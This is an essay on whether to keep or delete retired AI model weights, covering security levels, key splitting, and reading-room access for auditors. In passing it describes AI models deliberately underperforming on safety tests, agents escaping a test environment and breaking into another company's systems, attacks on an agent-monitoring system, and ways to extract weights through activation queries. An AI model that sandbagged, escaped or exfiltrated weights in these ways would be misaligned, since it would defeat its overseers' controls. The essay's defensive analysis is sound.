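Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of every model it releases raises the same question as smallpox, whether something dangerous should be kept. In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts most of the company's reasons for the promise but rejects the argument that keeping weights might stop models from misbehaving when they face replacement. He says a company should never have released a model if it has to choose its policies to avoid provoking that model.

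Häggström's main objection is based on the limits of safety tests. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release, but a capable model might hide what it can do, and people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its launch. A company could therefore discover that a model already in use is extremely dangerous, for example at designing biological weapons, attacking computer systems or improving itself. Häggström argues that the company must then be able to shut the model down at once. If the danger is severe enough, he thinks keeping the weights would be reckless, because an outsider might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them to outside computers. In his view, the company should then break its promise to keep the weights, and if this situation is plausible, it should not have made the promise.

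The last step is hasty, because a company can foresee an emergency and write an exception for it. Anthropic's later exception for extreme cases is a start, but the company has not said how dangerous a model would have to be to qualify or who would decide.

Researchers would also have good reasons to study such a model before deleting it. They would want to know why the tests had missed the danger. The tests might have been too easy, or the model might have deliberately done badly on them. The company's newer models might have the same ability, since developers often reuse data and methods, and researchers could best design a test for it by studying the dangerous model. Anthropic said one aim of its promise was to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", which matters when the first diagnosis may be wrong. Claude Fable 5 returned within three weeks of its suspension, which would have been impossible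 if Anthropic had deleted the weights on the first day.

A commenter on Häggström's post proposed a compromise in which the company would move the weights to an offline, maximum-security site, let safety researchers study them there, and delete them permanently on a fixed date. This is sensible because researchers would probably learn the most urgent lessons in the first year or two. But the smallpox deadlines show how a temporary arrangement can become permanent. Each time a deadline approached, scientists had unfinished work, and the people with the most to gain from an extension were also among the best qualified to judge whether it was necessary.

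The 1996 resolution made postponement particularly easy because the Assembly had to vote again before anyone could destroy the virus. Under an agreement on a dangerous model, deletion should instead go ahead unless reviewers with no stake in the research vote to delay it. Even this might not work, since the 1999 resolution set a deadline for destruction and the Assembly later changed it.

WHO's experts agreed to keep killed virus and pieces of DNA even if the live stocks were destroyed. Similarly, an archive that deletes a dangerous model could keep its test results, a description of its training and its recorded answers to harmless questions. There is no dependable way to make a harmless copy of the weights themselves, because it is hard to verify that a large model has lost a dangerous skill.

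### How weights differ from a virus

Growing a virus takes living cells and a specialised laboratory, but a thief could copy the trillion-parameter model in under half an hour and rent the servers to run it. Once someone had published the files, no government could recall them. WHO estimated in 2019 that the world had stockpiled 600 to 700 million doses of smallpox vaccine, but there is no general defence against a leaked model.

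Theft of weights is also harder to notice. Counting the vials would reveal that one was missing, although nobody had counted those in Bethesda. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the archive's next hash check will still pass. The archive would have to detect the copying from records of who connected to the machine and how much data left it.

Model weights are safer than smallpox samples when it comes to accidents. They cannot infect anyone, whereas in 1978 a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham caught the disease and died. A copy of the weights on a disconnected disk does nothing until someone loads it. But research is the main reason for keeping a dangerous model, and researchers have to run it. Each experiment requires people, working machines and a way to take results out of the room, all of which create opportunities for a leak. Keeping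 the weights sealed would be much safer, but researchers could then learn nothing from them.

Deletion is the hardest part to check. When South Africa destroyed its cloned pieces of smallpox DNA in January 2014, WHO's biosafety staff and other witnesses watched. For the main stocks, the experts in 1999 wanted heads of state to sign the certificate of destruction. Witnesses can likewise watch a shredder destroy a disk full of model weights, but they cannot see whether another copy exists. A widely used model may have been on thousands of chips in several data centres, including those of partners such as Amazon and Google, and there may be backups the developer has forgotten.

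A developer can make deletion more credible by storing weights only in encrypted form, keeping a register of every copy, and then destroying the decryption key, which would make the encrypted copies useless. But the chips must decrypt the weights to run the model, so an insider could have copied them at that point, and nobody can prove that the key had no duplicate. Outsiders can test a promise to keep a model by asking the company to run it, but they have no comparable test for a promise to delete one.

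This difference matters most between rivals. A government that suspects another of having stolen the model will not want to delete its own copy, for much the same reason that the United States and Russia kept their smallpox stocks. If thieves already have the weights, deleting the defenders' copy would remove their best means of working out what the thieves can do, and would add little safety.

A model's danger also changes more over time than a virus's does. Developers find cheaper ways to train models, so someone may be able to recreate a deleted model's abilities. If the cost halved each year, an ability that cost $100 million to train today would cost about $3 million in five years. Open-weight models may also catch up after a delay, and software companies can repair the flaws that an old model could find, so a thief would eventually gain little from stealing it.

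Deleting a model would therefore delay the return of a dangerous ability, perhaps by years, but would permanently destroy the particular model that people used and researchers wrote about. The delay can still be very valuable if defenders use it to prepare.

### Weighing research against theft

The archive can put these considerations into a simple rule. For a fixed period, say five years, it should keep the weights if

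V > p × H

where V is the value of having the weights, including the chance to study them later, p is the probability of a theft that deletion would have prevented, and H is the added harm if a theft happens. "Added" means beyond what the thieves could do with other models and tools. Deleting the archive's copy does not remove the risk of a theft from the developer, so p covers only the archive's copy unless everybody deletes theirs.

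Every number that follows is hypothetical. Suppose the research is worth $50 million and the chance of theft over five years is 1 percent. For each amount of added harm, the table shows the expected loss and the highest chance of theft at which the model would still be worth keeping. The last column shows that highest chance if the research is worth $500 million.

| Added harm | Expected loss at a 1 percent chance of theft | Highest acceptable chance, research worth $50 million | Highest acceptable chance, research worth $500 million |
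|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | 50 percent | Any |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 5 percent | 50 percent |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 0.5 percent | 5 percent |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 0.05 percent | 0.5 percent |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 0.005 percent | 0.05 percent |

At a 1 percent chance of theft, the archive should keep the model whose theft would add $1 billion in harm and delete the one whose theft would add $10 billion. Multiplying the research value by ten moves that boundary down by only one row. A tenfold change in any of the three inputs moves it equally far, so the most uncertain input, the added harm, usually determines the result. Experts might agree on the research value to within a factor of ten, but one could reasonably estimate the harm from a weapons-capable model at $1 billion and another at $1 trillion.

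The archive has more control over the chance of theft. With $100 billion at stake and research worth $50 million, better security would justify keeping the model if it cut the chance from 1 percent to below 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. But ten years without a theft is very little evidence that the chance is that low. For the most dangerous models, the rule can therefore favour deletion even though theft is unlikely, because nobody can show that it is unlikely enough.

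Waiting can reduce the expected harm from theft. Suppose the added harm starts at $100 billion and falls by 90 percent every two years as other models and defences improve, while the chance of theft stays at 0.2 percent a year.

| Years after the discovery | Added harm | Expected loss over the two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $100 billion | $400 million |
| 3 and 4 | $10 billion | $40 million |
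| 5 and 6 | $1 billion | $4 million |

About 90 percent of the expected loss falls in the first two years. An archive that received the model at the start of the fifth year would risk only a few million dollars for $50 million of research, so it should accept. But somebody has to hold the weights until then, and based on the same figures, it seems the developer should delete them immediately unless it can reduce the chance of theft to about 0.02 percent a year. If the danger did not fade, as might happen with a model that could design a new disease, waiting would not help.

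These figures leave out the possibility that the model is valuable in itself, which would raise V by an amount nobody can agree on. They also treat a catastrophe that kills millions as a large financial loss, and many people would reasonably refuse to accept such a risk for any amount of research. A government could address this objection by setting a limit on the chance of mass deaths and applying the rule only to models below that limit.

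Most retired models belong in the upper rows of the first table, because thieves would gain little from them that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's promise is right for those models, but Häggström is right about the ones in the lowest rows. A company should be free to delete those, and should agree in advance on who can order it to do so.

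## Storing weights so that they are neither lost nor stolen

Libraries protect their holdings by making many copies. Stanford University's LOCKSS program, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", lets libraries hold the same electronic journals and repair damaged files from one another's copies. Nobody gains much by stealing a journal that hundreds of libraries already have, but each extra copy of a closed model's weights gives thieves another target. Encrypting the copies can remove much of this added risk. How much more security the archive needs depends on who wants to steal the weights.

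### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. It also defines five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who could plausibly reach it |
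|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Almost any library |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target | A well-run national library |
| 3 | Organised criminals and dishonest insiders | A national archive |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | A weapons laboratory |
| 5 | The same states when the weights are a top priority | Perhaps nobody yet |

The ratings in the last column are estimates, because none of these institutions appears to have published one. A criminal group wrecked the British Library's servers in 2023, so the library was presumably below level three at the time.

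RAND has since added detail to the levels without replacing them. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security measures that an organisation could introduce in six to twelve months. A library starting from nothing would have to introduce about five a week to finish within a year, and few libraries have the staff for that. RAND adapted the list from a catalogue that American federal agencies already use, so the US National Archives would have a head start.

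A weapons laboratory has guards, vetted staff and computers with no outside connection, but it can still make mistakes. In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data disappeared from a vault at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) defines level five as security that could plausibly defeat attacks by states whose expertise is "years ahead of the public state of the art". Some of the original RAND team have proposed a national programme to reach that level, in an essay published by the American think tank IFP. A model archive shouldn't promise this level of security.

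The files that accompany the weights need protection too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to the know-how behind AI models, and warns that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The archive's written description of a model's design contains this kind of know-how, so it should stay encrypted along with the weights, and the staff who read it need as much vetting as those who handle the disks.

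The levels may also become harder to maintain as AI makes skilled attacks cheaper. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The median run of the newer model cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake helped the models, so the test doesn't show that AI can break into any well-defended organisation. Still, a defence that would have stopped a criminal group in 2024 may no longer be enough against the same group in 2030.

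### How well developers protect their weights

Anthropic and OpenAI are probably at about level three. Security reviews put both at or just below it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times story of 4 December. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) also reports that neither is adequately protected against state-backed hackers. EconoTimes does not name the reviewers, so it is hard to judge how thorough they were. Neither company appears to have publicly claimed a RAND level for itself in 2026.

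On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he wanted time to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to HuffPost Greece.

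Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has also set up highly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers that number typical of what AI tools are now finding across the industry.

Those 18,000 issues suggest that an archive could guard a retired model better than its developer, even with far less money. An archive can put an encrypted disk in a vault and leave it there, while a developer has to load current models onto chips that serve customers, and its engineers constantly change the software. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

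Any deposit should require the archive to match the developer's defences, which would currently put it at about level three. That is probably enough for most retired models. It would not be enough for a model that a hostile government badly wanted, particularly if the developer had improved its own defences and made the archive the easier target.

### Splitting the key

The archive can encrypt the weights and give copies of the encrypted files to several institutions. Nobody can read these files without the key, a random number of only 32 bytes. But if the archive loses the key, it loses the model, however many copies of the files survive. Keeping a second copy of the key would reduce this risk, but it would also give thieves another copy they could steal.

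The usual solution is to split the key into shares, so that any three of five custodians can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The archive picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and draws the curve 7 + 2x + 3x². Custodian 1 receives the curve's height at x = 1, custodian 2 its height at x = 2, and so on, so the five shares are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The key is the height at x = 0.

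Three points determine a curve of this type. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7, and any other three can do it with different multipliers. If custodians 1 and 2 have only their own two shares, each possible value for a third share gives a different key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, which makes every possible key equally likely to someone with two shares.

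To compare this with ordinary copying, suppose that over five years each custodian has a 5 percent chance of losing what it holds and a 5 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If five custodians each hold a full copy, the archive loses the model only if all five lose their copies, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003 percent. But a single leak exposes the model, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

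With a three-of-five key, theft requires at least three custodians to leak their shares, and loss requires at least three to lose theirs. There are ten ways to choose three custodians from five, so the chance that exactly three leak their shares is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113 percent. Adding the chance that four or five leak brings the total to 0.116 percent. The calculation for loss is the same.

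| Arrangement | Chance of loss | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Five full copies | 0.00003 percent | 23 percent |
| Five shares, any two rebuild the key | 0.003 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Five shares, any three rebuild the key | 0.12 percent | 0.12 percent |
| Five shares, any four rebuild the key | 2.3 percent | 0.003 percent |
| Seven shares, any four rebuild the key | 0.02 percent | 0.02 percent |

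The figures for shares assume that at least one copy of the encrypted files survives and that the thief already has a copy. The real chance of a leak is somewhat lower, because a thief with three shares but no files would have nothing to decrypt. An archive more worried about theft than loss could require four of the five shares.

### When custodians fail together

Custodians are rarely independent. Suppose all five keep their shares on the same type of device, and a flaw in its software has a 1 percent chance of exposing every share over five years. The chance of a leak then rises from 0.12 percent to 1.1 percent. Adding custodians who use the same type of device hardly helps, because even the four-of-seven arrangement would have a 1 percent chance of leaking.

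The shared flaw could determine whether the archive should keep a dangerous model at all. In the earlier example, theft of the model would add $100 billion in harm, so research worth $50 million justified at most a 0.05 percent chance of theft. A four-of-seven key meets that limit if its custodians are independent, but the shared flaw raises the risk to about 20 times the limit.

A government can cause the same problem if three of the five custodians are in one country, because a single court order could force them to rebuild the key or to destroy enough shares that nobody could rebuild it. A three-of-five key should therefore have no more than two custodians under any one government, so they must be spread across at least three countries. Countries that share laws should count as one, so Software Heritage's mirrors in Italy and Greece would not be fully separate. The same limit should apply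 to custodians who use the same device, software supplier or security contractor.

Even this arrangement fails if two governments act together, since they could control four shares between them. An archive could include a country that rarely cooperates with the others, but the developer's government might then forbid the deposit.

### Offline storage and key renewal

The encrypted files should be offline, on disks or tapes that no computer can reach until someone connects them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after the AI Security Institute's test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to remove internet access from systems that don't need it, and to take old systems offline if they can't be patched or monitored. An archive can easily do both, since neither the stored weights nor the old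 machines that run them need the internet.

An LTO-9 cartridge, a common tape format, holds 18 terabytes, so the 2-terabyte example model fits on one. Tapes can last for decades, but newer drives often can't read them, so the archive should copy the files to new tapes about every ten years. The yearly hash check requires reading every tape, which takes about 83 minutes for each copy of the model at 400 megabytes a second. Staff can hash the encrypted files, so they don't need the key for this check.

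Over decades, the key shares become the weaker part. Custodians retire, institutions merge, and people forget what is in the safe. If each custodian has a 5 percent chance of leaking its share in any five-year period, the chance that it leaks within fifty years is 40 percent. The chance that at least three of the five custodians leak theirs is 32 percent. The risk of losing the key grows just as quickly if nobody replaces missing shares.

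Custodians can prevent this by renewing the shares without changing the key. They jointly choose a new random curve whose height at x = 0 is zero, and each custodian adds the curve's height at its own x-value to its old share. If the new curve is 4x + x², the five custodians add 5, 12, 21, 32 and 45.

| Custodian | Old share | Addition | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| 2 | 23 | 12 | 35 |
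| 3 | 40 | 21 | 61 |
| 4 | 63 | 32 | 95 |
| 5 | 92 | 45 | 137 |

The new shares still give the right key, since 3 × 17 − 3 × 35 + 61 = 7. But a thief who stole custodian 1's old share and later obtained new shares from custodians 2 and 3 would get the wrong key, 3 × 12 − 3 × 35 + 61 = −8, because all three shares must come from the same period. If the custodians renewed their shares every five years and destroyed the old ones, the chance of a leak over fifty years would fall from 32 percent to about 1.2 percent. They could also use each renewal to find out who has lost a share and issue a replacement.

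None of this helps if someone has already copied the whole key. The archive must then encrypt the weights again with a new key and destroy every file encrypted with the old one.

### Encryption that ages

An encryption method can become too weak while the files it protects are still secret. The United States adopted a cipher called DES as a federal standard in 1977. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days. An archive that had used DES in 1977 to keep files secret for fifty years would have lost that protection within twenty-one.

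On 2 December 2026, American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Thieves could do the same with an archive's encrypted weights. Improving the encryption later would not protect copies already stolen, so the archive should know where every copy is and keep them all off public networks.

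The warnings mainly concern public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secrets without first sharing a key. Large quantum computers could break older forms, such as RSA. Governments are moving to replacements, but these may also weaken. Anthropic reported on 30 November that an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to the mathematics behind two of these replacements. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the company said this was not a practical attack but left the company somewhat less confident in them over the long run.

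An archive can largely avoid this problem because stored weights do not need public-key encryption. It can encrypt them with AES-256, a standard cipher that uses a single secret key, and hand out the key shares in person. Cryptographers expect AES-256 to remain secure even against quantum computers. The security of Shamir's method of splitting a key does not depend on a calculation being difficult, so faster computers won't let two custodians work out the key.

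Nobody can guarantee that AES-256 will remain secure until 2076. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to replace an algorithm as the real measure of readiness. The cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan recommends combining several systems, according to Free Press Journal. An archive could do both by encrypting the weights with two unrelated ciphers under separate keys. If either cipher began to look weak, staff could add another layer without removing the old ones, so the weights would stay unreadable throughout.

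It matters less if the encryption on an ordinary model becomes breakable over time, because a thief who copies the encrypted files in 2027 and opens them in 2060 will probably have a model of only historical interest. The archive should not rely on encryption alone to protect a model that stays dangerous.

### Dormant weights and loaded weights

These protections are strongest while nobody uses the model. Before the model can run, the custodians have to rebuild the key and the archive has to decrypt the weights into the memory of many chips. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a mode designed to stop the computer's operator from reading the chips' memory. This helps against a dishonest technician, but the archive then has to trust the chip's maker.

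If each session with a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, weekly sessions over five years would have a combined chance of 23 percent, the same as keeping five unencrypted copies. A single session in that time, to check a port to new hardware, would have a 0.1 percent chance. An archive should therefore load a dangerous model rarely and for a definite purpose, and plan several experiments for the same session.

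The archive can also limit how much data leaves the secure room. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 2 kilobytes, so 1,000 answers a day come to 2 megabytes. If the only outgoing connection were limited to that amount per day, sending 2 terabytes of weights would take about 2,700 years. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the room would still need guards and searches. Researchers who want to examine the numbers inside the model, not just its answers, would need a much higher limit.

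## Access for historians and auditors without releasing the weights

An archive can let visitors use a model in a secure room without giving them a copy of the weights, but it has to decide what they can do with the model there. A historian usually wants to talk to the model as the public did, with the original system prompt and settings. A scientist repeating an old experiment wants to run the same prompts with the same settings each time. An auditor looking for faults or dangerous abilities may need to examine the model's internals or alter them.

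### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of the system a user can reach. With black-box access, users send prompts and read answers, as customers do. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word or some of the activations (the intermediate numbers the model calculates for a particular prompt).

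White-box access covers everything inside the model. Users can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the output. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, and copy the weights. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which users can run any process on the model but can't copy it. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as its training data, source code and internal test results.

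| Access | What the user can do | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers | How did the model describe a politician? |
| Grey-box | Also see probabilities or some activations | How likely was the model to produce a quotation in an old newspaper? |
| De facto white-box | Also use gradients and fine-tune the model | Did the model have a dangerous ability that it had learned not to show? |
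| White-box | Also copy the weights | The same questions, on the user's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Read the documents and data behind the model | Did the developer know about a fault before release? |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. Black-box access is also enough for most historians, provided the archive has kept the system prompts.

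Auditors often need to do more than question a model. Questions can reveal a fault, but no finite number of good answers proves that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor with access to the model's activations could train a simple program to predict from them whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the program did no better than chance, the activations probably didn't encode the user's politics, so the model could hardly tailor its answers to them. This is better evidence than a list of balanced answers, though a more powerful program might have detected the user's politics.

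Fine-tuning can expose abilities that ordinary questioning does not reveal. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and further training on a few harmful examples can make it accessible again. An auditor who can only ask questions may mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. This matters when an archive decides how widely to open a model.

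*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) reported that white-box access had been the most useful kind for finding harmful behaviour in open models, but that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on closed ones. An archive that offered de facto white-box access would therefore give researchers something developers had rarely, if ever, given them.

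### Reading rooms

Under the British regulations on digital legal deposit, readers go to one of the six deposit libraries and open the work on a library terminal. Only one reader in each library can view a particular work at a time, and readers can't take away a digital copy. They need a library card, but they don't have to justify their research.

A reading room would suit a historian who wants to spend an afternoon talking to an ordinary retired model. But an archive should drop the rule of one reader at a time, because it imitates the limits of a printed book, and a model needs the same expensive chips for one reader as for twenty. Even a reading room may be too strict for the least dangerous models, since Anthropic already lets outsiders apply to use Claude Opus 3 over the internet.

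### Research data centres

Scientists who study confidential government records go through a much stricter procedure. In the United States, they can work with records on individual people and businesses in secure facilities that federal statistical agencies run with research institutions, according to the Census Bureau's *About Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*.

A researcher applies through a website shared by 16 statistical agencies. She describes her purpose, the data she needs and the hypotheses she will test, according to an official filing on omb.report. Some agencies also ask for a list of the variables. The agencies judge every application by common criteria and must let applicants appeal a refusal, according to another filing on omb.report.

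If the Census Bureau approves a researcher's project, it checks her background and has her swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath can mean up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. She then works at a terminal that displays the data but stores none of it. Before she takes a table away, staff check that nobody could use it to identify a person or company. The Census Bureau also offers remote access to selected datasets for some projects.

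Agencies have 12 weeks to review an application for one agency's data and 24 weeks for data from several agencies. The *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from NCSES, which manages the website, gives the average times.

| Type of application | Limit | Average in 2025 | Average since December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 84 days | 53 days | 75 days |
| Several agencies | 168 days | 129 days | 115 days |
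| Needs approval from outside the system, such as from a state government | None | Not given | 196 days |

Researchers submitted 1,191 applications between December 2022 and the end of 2025, excluding those later withdrawn. They submitted 317 in 2025, compared with an average of 437 a year in 2023 and 2024. The number fell partly because four agencies stopped reviewing applications, postponed their application periods or removed datasets from the catalogue. Deadlines in official policy did not prevent this, and a model archive with a small staff could easily stop admitting people too.

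These figures cover all confidential data from the 16 agencies, not just data used in the secure rooms. The Census Bureau says outside researchers have used its own records in more than 600 projects at the centres, and it publishes a list of the projects. The agencies don't seem to publish a count of breaches. The centres are therefore good evidence that researchers will accept strict controls, but weaker evidence that the controls work.

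Staff at Britain's Office for National Statistics summarised this kind of system in the early 2000s as the "five safes". The table applies their framework to a model archive.

| Part | Question | Data centre | Model archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use? | Agencies review the purpose | Reviewers ask why the project needs this model |
| Safe people | Will the researcher follow the rules? | Background check and oath | Identity check, training and a signed agreement |
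| Safe settings | Does the room prevent misuse? | Terminals that store nothing | Machines with no internet and a limited outgoing connection |
| Safe data | Could the material itself do harm? | Agencies remove names | The archive gives the lowest level of access that will answer the question |
| Safe outputs | Could the results do harm? | Staff check the tables | Staff check the answers and any exported numbers |

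An agency's records still yield useful statistics after it removes the names, but removing a dangerous skill from a model produces a different model. An archive therefore has to rely more on the other four.

### Sending the experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service, lets scientists study the internals of large open-weight models without running them on their own computers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes how it works. A researcher uses software called NNsight on her laptop to write a short program that specifies which of the model's internal numbers to read or change. NNsight turns the program into a list of steps called an intervention graph and sends it to NDIF, which runs the model, carries out the steps and returns the results she asked for. Many researchers can share one loaded model.

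Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model stores the country in the prompt "The capital of Australia is". She runs the prompt again with "Canada", copies the activations from one layer of that run, and inserts them at the same place in the Australia run. If the answer changes from "Canberra" to "Ottawa", the copied activations probably encoded the country. She needs only two probabilities as output, which take up a few bytes.

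An archive of closed models would have to guard against users stealing the weights, which NDIF doesn't have to do for open models. A layer multiplies a list of activations by a table of weights. If a user replaces the list with a single 1 followed by zeros, the result is the first column of the table. By moving the 1 along the list, she can read out the whole table without being given access to the weights themselves.

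Casper and colleagues warn of this kind of reconstruction and suggest letting developers object to particular requests, with a third party settling the dispute. They also describe a system in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model before submitting them to run on the real one. An archive could give researchers a small model with the same layout, which would reduce the time they needed in the secure room. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how much each type of access adds to the risk of theft as an open research question.

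### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest existing practice for closed models is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders examine a developer's systems from inside the company. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the first took place in March 2026. An employee of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

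In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not query the model involved, so in that respect they had less access than a customer has to a model on sale.

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive such access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers and office space but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow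 redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Newer evaluators get less access and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of these terms. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. As a result, readers can't properly check METR's reasoning.

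On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. This is close to the white-box work that outsiders had not tried on closed models as of January, but Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

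*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, some internal tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce says that this isn't employee-like access. It takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

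Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. thezvi welcomed the projects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but pointed out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

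These criticisms are fair, because Altman promised more. An archive could avoid the main problem by choosing the readers itself instead of leaving the choice to the developer. It would lose that advantage if the deposit agreement let the developer veto readers or edit their findings. The agreement should let the developer request redactions only for specific secrets, and an arbitrator should decide on those requests.

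The Indian Express article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. That worry should fade as a retired model ages, but its engineers may also become hard to reach. The archive would therefore need the internal test results and documents when the model is deposited.

### What controlled access still leaks

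Old models may be easy to trick into giving harmful answers, because people keep discovering new ways around safety training and nobody updates a retired model to resist them. An archive could run a modern filter alongside the model and have it alert staff instead of blocking the answer, so that historians still see the original output. The archive should be stricter with a model that still has unusual abilities. It should also destroy any fine-tuned version when the project ends, unless there is a good reason to keep it.

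A user can also imitate a model by training another one on its answers. In 2023 a team at Stanford paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model and used them to teach a small version of Meta's Llama to follow instructions. Other researchers later found that imitations copy a model's style better than its knowledge. Few people would go through vetting to imitate an outdated model when they could pay to use a current one. The exception is a model that its developer withdrew because it was too capable.

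The most serious loss would be the weights. If the only outgoing connection carries at most 1 gigabyte a day, copying the example model's 2,000 gigabytes takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. A thief could shorten that time by rounding the weights.

| Version that the thief copies | Size | Days at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original, two bytes per weight | 2,000 GB | 2,000 |
| One byte per weight | 1,000 GB | 1,000 |
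| Half a byte per weight | 500 GB | 500 |

The limit must apply to the archive as a whole. If 20 researchers each had their own daily gigabyte and worked together, they could remove the smallest version in 25 days. Staff should also watch for anyone who uses the full allowance every day, since removing that version would take 500 days, which is long enough to notice a pattern.

A room that sends out only text should keep the 2-megabyte limit, which would be enough for 1,000 answers a day. The 1-gigabyte limit is for people who study the model's internals. If the model has 100 layers and produces 16,000 activations per layer for each token, at two bytes each, that comes to 3.2 megabytes per token. One gigabyte would then hold the activations for about 312 tokens, which is less than one long answer. Researchers would therefore have to do their analysis inside the room and take away only the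 results.

The daily limit does not prevent imitation. The Stanford team's 52,000 examples were about 20 megabytes of text, or 2 percent of one day's allowance. To prevent imitation, the archive has to restrict how many answers each person can take out.

### A request from start to finish

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether the example model described politicians from two parties differently, and whether any difference came from the model or from the developer's system prompt. She plans to ask 10 questions about each of 200 politicians, asking each question five times with the system prompt and five times without it. She also wants to test whether the model's activations show which party a user supports.

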